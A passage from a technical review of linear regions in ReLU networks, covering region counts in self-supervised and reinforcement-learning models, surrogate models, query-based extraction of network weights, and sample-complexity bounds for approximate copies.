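| BYOL | Self-distillation | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions to reach comparable accuracy. The best example is SimCLR on MNIST, which had 38 percent as many regions as SupCon and was two percentage points less accurate. But every self-supervised network was less accurate than every network trained with labels.

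Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and number of regions is about 0.61 on MNIST and 0.64 on Fashion-MNIST. Methods with more regions tended to be more accurate, whereas in the paired tests by Novak and colleagues, fewer transitions usually went with better generalization. Seven methods are too few to rule out chance, and most of the correlation comes from the difference between training with and without labels. MoCo was an exception on MNIST, with more regions than triplet loss but an accuracy 19 points lower.

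We also can't tell from the counts whether Fashion-MNIST requires more regions because it is harder. Muthivhi and van Zyl's classifier had six times as many regions on Fashion-MNIST as on MNIST, but the network they used for Fashion-MNIST also had about 2.5 times as many parameters. The accuracies were low as well. The classifier got 88 percent of MNIST digits right, about the same as the single averaged affine map that Sattelberg and colleagues extracted from a dense network.

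Muthivhi and van Zyl's experiment on collapse is more informative. A self-distillation network collapses when it gives every image the same description, which means it has learned nothing useful. The researchers caused this by removing the part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. The network lost 95 percent of its regions within about 150 training steps, while the spread of its descriptions, the usual warning sign, began to shrink only around step 400. This supports the view that a sudden drop in the count, like the one with 10,000 random labels, can indicate that a network has stopped distinguishing its inputs.

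### Policies for simulated bodies

In reinforcement learning, a network called the policy chooses actions and learns by trial and error which ones bring the most reward. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a policy develops more regions where it needs fine control. The researchers trained ReLU networks of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, to move four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a running creature called HalfCheetah.

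As the body moves, its state traces a path through the network's input space. Cohan and colleagues counted every region boundary the path crossed, including those between one time step and the next. They divided this number by the length of the path and the number of hidden units to get a density they could compare across networks.

They counted region crossings along two kinds of path. The first was the path of the fully trained policy, which they kept fixed while they counted the regions of earlier versions of the network along it. For HalfCheetah, the number of crossings on this path rose by about 50 percent during training. The second was the path that each version of the policy produced itself. The number of crossings rose there too, but the paths lengthened faster as the body learned to move, so the number of crossings per unit of length fell. Whether training makes the regions finer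 therefore depends on which path one uses.

Here too, the number of crossings grew mainly in proportion to the number of hidden units, and was slightly higher in deeper networks. After correction for size, the densities of all the networks were within about 30 percent of one another. This supports using regions per unit to compare networks of different sizes.

A 50 percent rise is small compared with the change in behavior, since every network went from untrained to nearly the best known performance on its task. Cohan and colleagues conclude that the complexity of a trained policy doesn't come mainly from extra regions along its path. The improvement must then come largely from where the boundaries lie and which affine map applies on each side, and counting regions measures neither. Engineers use the same principle in gain scheduling, where a controller switches between linear rules as conditions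 change and its performance depends on choosing the right rule for each condition.

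## What a stand-in model has to reproduce

Anyone who wants to replace a network with a surrogate needs to know how many affine pieces the surrogate will have. They also need to know how many queries it takes to build, where a query means running the network on a chosen input and recording the output. Both numbers depend on how closely the surrogate has to match the network. Three standards are common:

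- Exact equality: the surrogate gives the network's output on every possible input. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call this functional equivalence.
- Bounded error: the two outputs differ by at most ε. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add a second number δ, the share of inputs on which the surrogate may miss by more. With δ = 0, the bound has to hold everywhere.
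- Class agreement: the surrogate predicts the same class as the network on inputs from a chosen distribution, even if the outputs themselves differ.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a faithful copy, which has to repeat the network's mistakes, from a copy built for accuracy on the task, which should avoid them.

### Three functions with the same region count

The three functions below each have 1,024 linear pieces of equal width on the interval from 0 to 1. The "parabola" joins 1,025 evenly spaced points on the curve x² with straight lines. The "tall sawtooth" is the ten-fold tent, which swings between 0 and 1. The "low sawtooth" is the tall one multiplied by 0.001.

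| Measure | Parabola | Tall sawtooth | Low sawtooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Classes of pieces under rigid motion | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope spread (standard deviation) | 0.58 | 1,024 | 1.02 |
| Total slope change | 2 | 2.1 million | 2,095 |
| Absolute deviation | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Pieces needed within 0.0025 | 8 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Pieces needed within 0.0001 | 36 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

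The parabola's slopes rise in equal steps from about 0 to about 2, so no two pieces have the same slope, and the standard deviation of the slopes is about 2/√12 = 0.58. The slope changes by 2/1,024 at each of the 1,023 bends, which adds up to about 2. The area between the parabola and the straight line joining its ends is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The tall sawtooth's slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024 and average zero. Its slope changes by 2,048 in absolute value at each of its 1,023 bends, for a total of 2,095,104. Its average absolute deviation from the line joining its ends is 0.5. As explained earlier, all its pieces form one class. Multiplying the sawtooth by 0.001 divides the slope measures and the absolute deviation by 1,000 and leaves the number of classes at one.

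For the parabola, the best affine piece of width h has an error of about h²/8. A tolerance of 0.0025 therefore allows pieces up to 0.141 wide, so the parabola needs eight. Chords would take ten, but the definition in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* allows any continuous piecewise linear function. For the tall sawtooth, a surrogate with an error below 0.5 has to rise and fall wherever the sawtooth does, so it needs all 1,024 pieces. The constant 0.0005 is always within 0.0005 of the low sawtooth.

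All three functions have the same region count. Counting rigid-motion classes, as Takai and colleagues do, distinguishes the parabola from the two sawtooths but doesn't distinguish the sawtooths from each other. It also ranks the parabola far above the tall sawtooth, which takes many more pieces to reproduce. Slope spread and total slope change both rank the low sawtooth above the parabola, although a constant nearly reproduces the low sawtooth. The bound on the number of chords from the section on slopes still holds for the low sawtooth, but it allows 458 chords where one piece is enough.

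At a tolerance of 0.0025, absolute deviation correctly ranks the functions by how many pieces they need, but it is a poor guide to the number of pieces. The tall sawtooth has three times the parabola's deviation and needs 128 times as many pieces. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the ranking is also wrong, and slope spread is the better guide. The low sawtooth has by far the smallest deviation but needs 28 times as many pieces as the parabola.

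*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* credits Mhaskar and Poggio (2020) with observing that the best number of pieces depends on the function being approximated. As with |x| and the zigzag earlier, it also depends on the tolerance. The parabola needs more pieces than the low sawtooth at one tolerance and fewer at another, so no measure that ignores the tolerance can rank them correctly at both.

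### An exact copy need not list the regions

If the stand-in model is a list of affine maps, its length is the number of regions. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) presents algorithms that compute every region of a trained network, and a way to store the function on any region to speed up later predictions.

An exact copy that isn't a list can be much shorter, as the ten-fold tent showed earlier. This is also true of the parabola, which has the same ingredients as the sawtooths. A chord of x² with width h lies h²/4 above the curve at its midpoint, wherever the chord is. Replacing every chord with two half as wide therefore lowers the graph by a sawtooth of height h²/4. Starting from the single chord y = x and doing this ten times gives

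$$x-\frac{T_1(x)}{4}-\frac{T_2(x)}{4^2}-\dots-\frac{T_{10}(x)}{4^{10}},$$

where T_k is the k-fold tent. Ten layers of three units can compute this sum, with two units per layer for the next tent and one to carry the running total. Either sawtooth takes ten layers of two units. All three functions thus have exact copies with at most 30 units, although a list of their pieces has 1,024 entries.

### Recovering a network from its region boundaries

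Many regions share the same units and weights, so someone who can only query a network can copy it without visiting most of its regions. Rolnick and Kording prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) that the outputs alone often suffice to identify a ReLU network's architecture, weights and biases. With one hidden layer, the main steps are:

1. Move along a line until the slope changes. Some unit i switches there.
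2. Measure the slope in every input direction on each side of this point. The difference between the two gradients is the slope jump v_i∇s_i, which equals the unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight.
3. Calculate the bias from the position of the switch.
4. Repeat until every unit has turned up. Then work out on which side of its boundary each unit is on, and fit the remaining affine part.

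These steps don't determine how each unit's scale is divided between its input and output weights. The division doesn't affect the function, so no query could reveal it and an exact copy doesn't have to reproduce it.

One crossing per unit is enough because each unit's hyperplane runs through the whole input space. In a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, the hyperplanes generally cut the space into 2¹²⁸ regions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each hyperplane separates 2¹²⁷ pairs of neighboring regions, and the slope changes by the same amount across it in every pair.

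Deeper networks take more work, since the first slope change found on a line may come from a unit in any layer. It is possible to sort them because later boundaries usually fold where they cross others, while first-layer boundaries never do. Rolnick and Kording expect the number of queries for the first layer to grow like

$$n_{\text{in}}\,(n_1+\dots+n_L)\,\log n_1,$$

where n_in is the number of inputs and n₁, …, n_L are the layer widths. A rough reading is that measuring one boundary takes about n_in queries, a line crosses about as many boundaries as there are units, and it takes about log n₁ lines to meet every first-layer unit. With a single hidden layer, the formula is the number of first-layer weights times a logarithm. In their tests, the queries grew linearly with the width of the layer. For later layers, they consider growth in proportion to the number of parameters possible but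 don't guarantee it.

Carlini and colleagues improved on this method. They measure how the slope changes at each switch, recover one layer, remove its effect and go on to the next. The numbers of queries per weight below follow from their results:

| Layer sizes, from inputs to output | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 2,966,000 | 30 |
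| 10–10–10–1 | 210 | 66,000 | 312 |
| 10–20–20–1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |

The paper lists 420 parameters for the 10–20–20–1 network, but its layer sizes give 620 weights. Every copy's worst error was below 10⁻⁷ on inputs between 0 and 1. Going from 32 to 128 hidden units multiplies the number of regions over the whole input space by 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸), the number of weights by four, and the number of queries by five. The number of queries needed to make these copies therefore follows the number of weights much more closely than the number of regions.

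Rolnick and Kording's method did less well in the same comparison. It took about 4.2 million queries for the network with 210 weights. For the 10–20–20–1 network, it failed in ten attempts, with about 34 million queries, so its scaling in deeper layers remains unproven in practice.

Carlini and colleagues also make strong assumptions about the attacker, who knows the architecture, can submit any input and receives the raw output in 64-bit precision. Their method would not work on a network whose activation function isn't piecewise linear.

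Some small networks are hard to copy exactly even under these conditions. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with two hidden layers and a width of 3k require about p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. One can build such a network from k narrow tent-shaped functions, each made of three units and peaking at a single value of a different input. A further unit switches on only if all k inputs are at their peaks, so the output is nonzero on only a fraction p^(−k) of the possible inputs. For k = 4 and pixels with 256 possible values, finding an input with nonzero output can take 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, queries.

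This function has only 17 linear regions, 16 on the spike and one around it. A network with few linear regions or few weights can therefore still take many queries to copy, because the queries have to find a region that occupies almost none of the space.

Requiring only a low average error removes this obstacle, because missing a tiny spike barely changes the average. *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, by Chen, Klivans and Meka, gives an algorithm that can copy any ReLU network with one hidden layer. The copy has a low squared error averaged over Gaussian inputs, and the algorithm's running time and number of queries grow only polynomially.

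### How many samples an approximate copy needs

Suppose every input to a network lies between 0 and 1, and we know only that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any single input. How many queries does it take to guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere?

Divide the d-dimensional input space into small cubes with sides of length 1/m, m along each axis, and query the center of each. No input is farther than 1/(2m) from the center of its cube, so a surrogate that uses the center's output throughout the cube has an error of at most L/(2m). This is within the tolerance if m is at least L/(2ε). The number of queries is then about

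$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

No other choice of queries does better in the worst case. Suppose we make fewer than m^d queries and every answer is 0. Then at least one cube has no query inside it. The true function could be zero everywhere, or it could have a pyramid of height L/(2m) in that cube, pointing up or down. All three functions fit the answers. Whatever value the surrogate gives at the center of the cube, it is off by at least L/(2m) for one of the two pyramids.

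With a tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives the following numbers:

| Number of inputs | Samples if L = 1 | Samples if L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | about 10²³⁶ |

Making the function five times flatter greatly reduces the number of points needed for full coverage, but the number is still impossibly large for images, because the slope affects only the base of the power and the number of inputs is the exponent. Low sensitivity alone makes full coverage feasible only when L is at most 2ε, and then the whole function is within ε of a constant.

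Jacobian norms can also make L look smaller than it is, because they measure the Euclidean length of the gradient. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 784 pixels, L is 28, because changing every pixel by 1 in the right direction changes the output by 28.

The region count doesn't help here either. With d inputs, the pyramid has 2d faces, so the function has at most 2d + 1 regions. For ten inputs, that is at most 21 regions, yet ruling out the function can take ten billion samples.

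Finding a good surrogate is thus a different problem from verifying that it is good. A constant reproduces the low sawtooth to within 0.0025, but someone who knows only that the slopes don't exceed 1.024 needs about 205 samples (1.024/0.005) to be sure of this. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) describes a similar gap in the search for a function's maximum, where certifying that an answer is accurate is sometimes much harder than finding one.

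Knowing more about the network can drastically reduce the number of queries needed. Carlini and colleagues needed only about three million for a network with 784 inputs because they knew its architecture, which rules out almost all of the functions that the worst case allows. Restricting the inputs also reduces the number. If the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, the exponent is roughly k instead of d, but the guarantee then covers only inputs on the manifold.

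### Inputs unlike the training data

An average over training data gives no weight to places where there are no data. Take a network that computes

y = 1,000·max(0, x − 1.1)

and suppose that all its training inputs lie between 0 and 1. On the data, the average Jacobian norm, slope spread, rugosity (for small steps) and absolute deviation are all zero, and the constant 0 is a perfect surrogate. At x = 1.2, the constant is wrong by 100.

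A surrogate's average error on old data limits its average error on new data that resemble the old. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common, the average error rises by at most a factor of c, and so does the share of inputs on which the surrogate misses by more than ε. Suppose a lender's surrogate is badly wrong for 0.5 percent of last year's applicants. If no type of applicant becomes more than ten times as common this year, it will be badly wrong for at most 5 percent. If a type of applicant appears who was absent from last year's data, c is infinite and the old average gives no limit.

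Stand-in models built from the regions around the data have the same limitation. Trimmel and colleagues extract the affine maps of the regions that contain training inputs and use them to approximate the network's outputs on test inputs. Gamba and colleagues say this partly recovers the full network's performance. Their main comparisons use paths anchored to training images, so their finding that wide networks become more nearly linear applies to the area around those images.

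Region counts can behave differently away from the data too. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) compares the number of regions in small spheres around training inputs, test inputs and two kinds of random inputs over 20 epochs of training. The number tended to fall and then rise in all four groups, but the trend was clearer around the training and test inputs than around the random ones.

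A global region count covers inputs outside the data, which is an advantage over any average. In the example above, the count is 2, so the constant 0 can't match the network on every input. But the count would also be 2 if the slope were 0.001 instead of 1,000, or if the bend were at 50 instead of 1.1. For the network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden units, the global count is 2¹²⁸ for almost any weights, so it carries no information about what that network learned.

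A region count is most useful when it equals one, because the network is then affine everywhere and d + 1 well-chosen queries determine it completely. Likewise, if a sphere around an input contains only one region, a single affine map is exact throughout the sphere. Sampling slopes cannot prove this, however many are sampled. The 2020 study of local areas can identify such spheres because it uses an upper bound that becomes exact in this case.

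A worst-case slope gives a different kind of protection. Suppose that a surrogate is within ε of the network at some training input, and that the slopes of the two functions never exceed L and M. At a distance r from that input, their outputs can differ by at most

$$\varepsilon+(L+M)\,r.$$

This bound allows for the sudden rise at 1.1 because L must be at least 1,000. It also grows with distance, so it is weak for inputs far from all the data. Only loose upper bounds on L are available for deep networks, as explained in the section on slopes.

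### Agreement on the predicted class

Many surrogates only have to reproduce a decision. Suppose that each of the three functions is a score, and that the network predicts the positive class when the score is above a threshold. A surrogate with one output then has to cross the threshold in the same places, and a single affine piece can cross it only once. The number of pieces needed to reproduce every decision is therefore:

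| Threshold | Parabola | Tall sawtooth | Low sawtooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the parabola changes class once, at x = 0.7071. The straight line x − 0.2071 gives the same classifications, although its value is off by as much as 0.21. The line only has to cross the threshold at the same point, which lies in one of the 1,024 regions, and doesn't have to reproduce the other 1,023.

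The low sawtooth never reaches a threshold of 0.5, so a constant is enough to reproduce its decisions. With a threshold of 0.0005, the low sawtooth makes the same decisions as the tall one does with a threshold of 0.5, and a surrogate needs all 1,024 pieces to reproduce them. The constant 0.0005 is within 0.0005 of the low sawtooth's score everywhere, but it gives the wrong class on half of the inputs. Absolute deviation is equally misleading here, because it is 1,000 times smaller for the low sawtooth than for the tall one, even though the two make identical decisions.

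If a surrogate's error is at most ε, it can assign a different class from the network only where the network's score is within ε of the threshold. With several classes and an error of at most ε in each logit, the two can disagree only where the network's two largest logits are within 2ε of each other.

For the parabola with a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.0025, this leaves inputs between about 0.7053 and 0.7089, or 0.35 percent of the interval, in four of the 1,024 regions. Errors in those regions can matter a great deal if the data cluster there. A surrogate that puts the crossing at 0.70 disagrees with the network on only 0.7 percent of evenly spread inputs. But if 30 percent of a lender's applicants have scores between 0.70 and the network's crossing, the surrogate disagrees on 30 percent of all applicants.

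Counting linear regions near the training data may miss the regions that determine whether a stand-in agrees with the original network. In the grokking experiments described earlier, regions moved away from the training points and toward the decision boundary late in training. The count near the data then falls, while the function becomes more finely divided around the decision boundary, which is the part a classifier's stand-in has to copy. If the standard is agreement, a more relevant count would cover only the pieces of the decision boundary that inputs are likely to come near.

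Jagielski and colleagues expect agreement on realistic data to be much easier than exact equality, because such data usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold. But they also cite a result by Das and colleagues on the difficulty of learning random networks with binary inputs and outputs from samples. Methods that use the data only through noisy averages, as most common forms of training do, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth.

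The average region count does not indicate this difficulty, because in random networks the count depends on the number of units and hardly on depth. The fading similarity between gradients at different inputs in deep random networks is a more plausible sign, since examples at one input then provide little information about the function at another.
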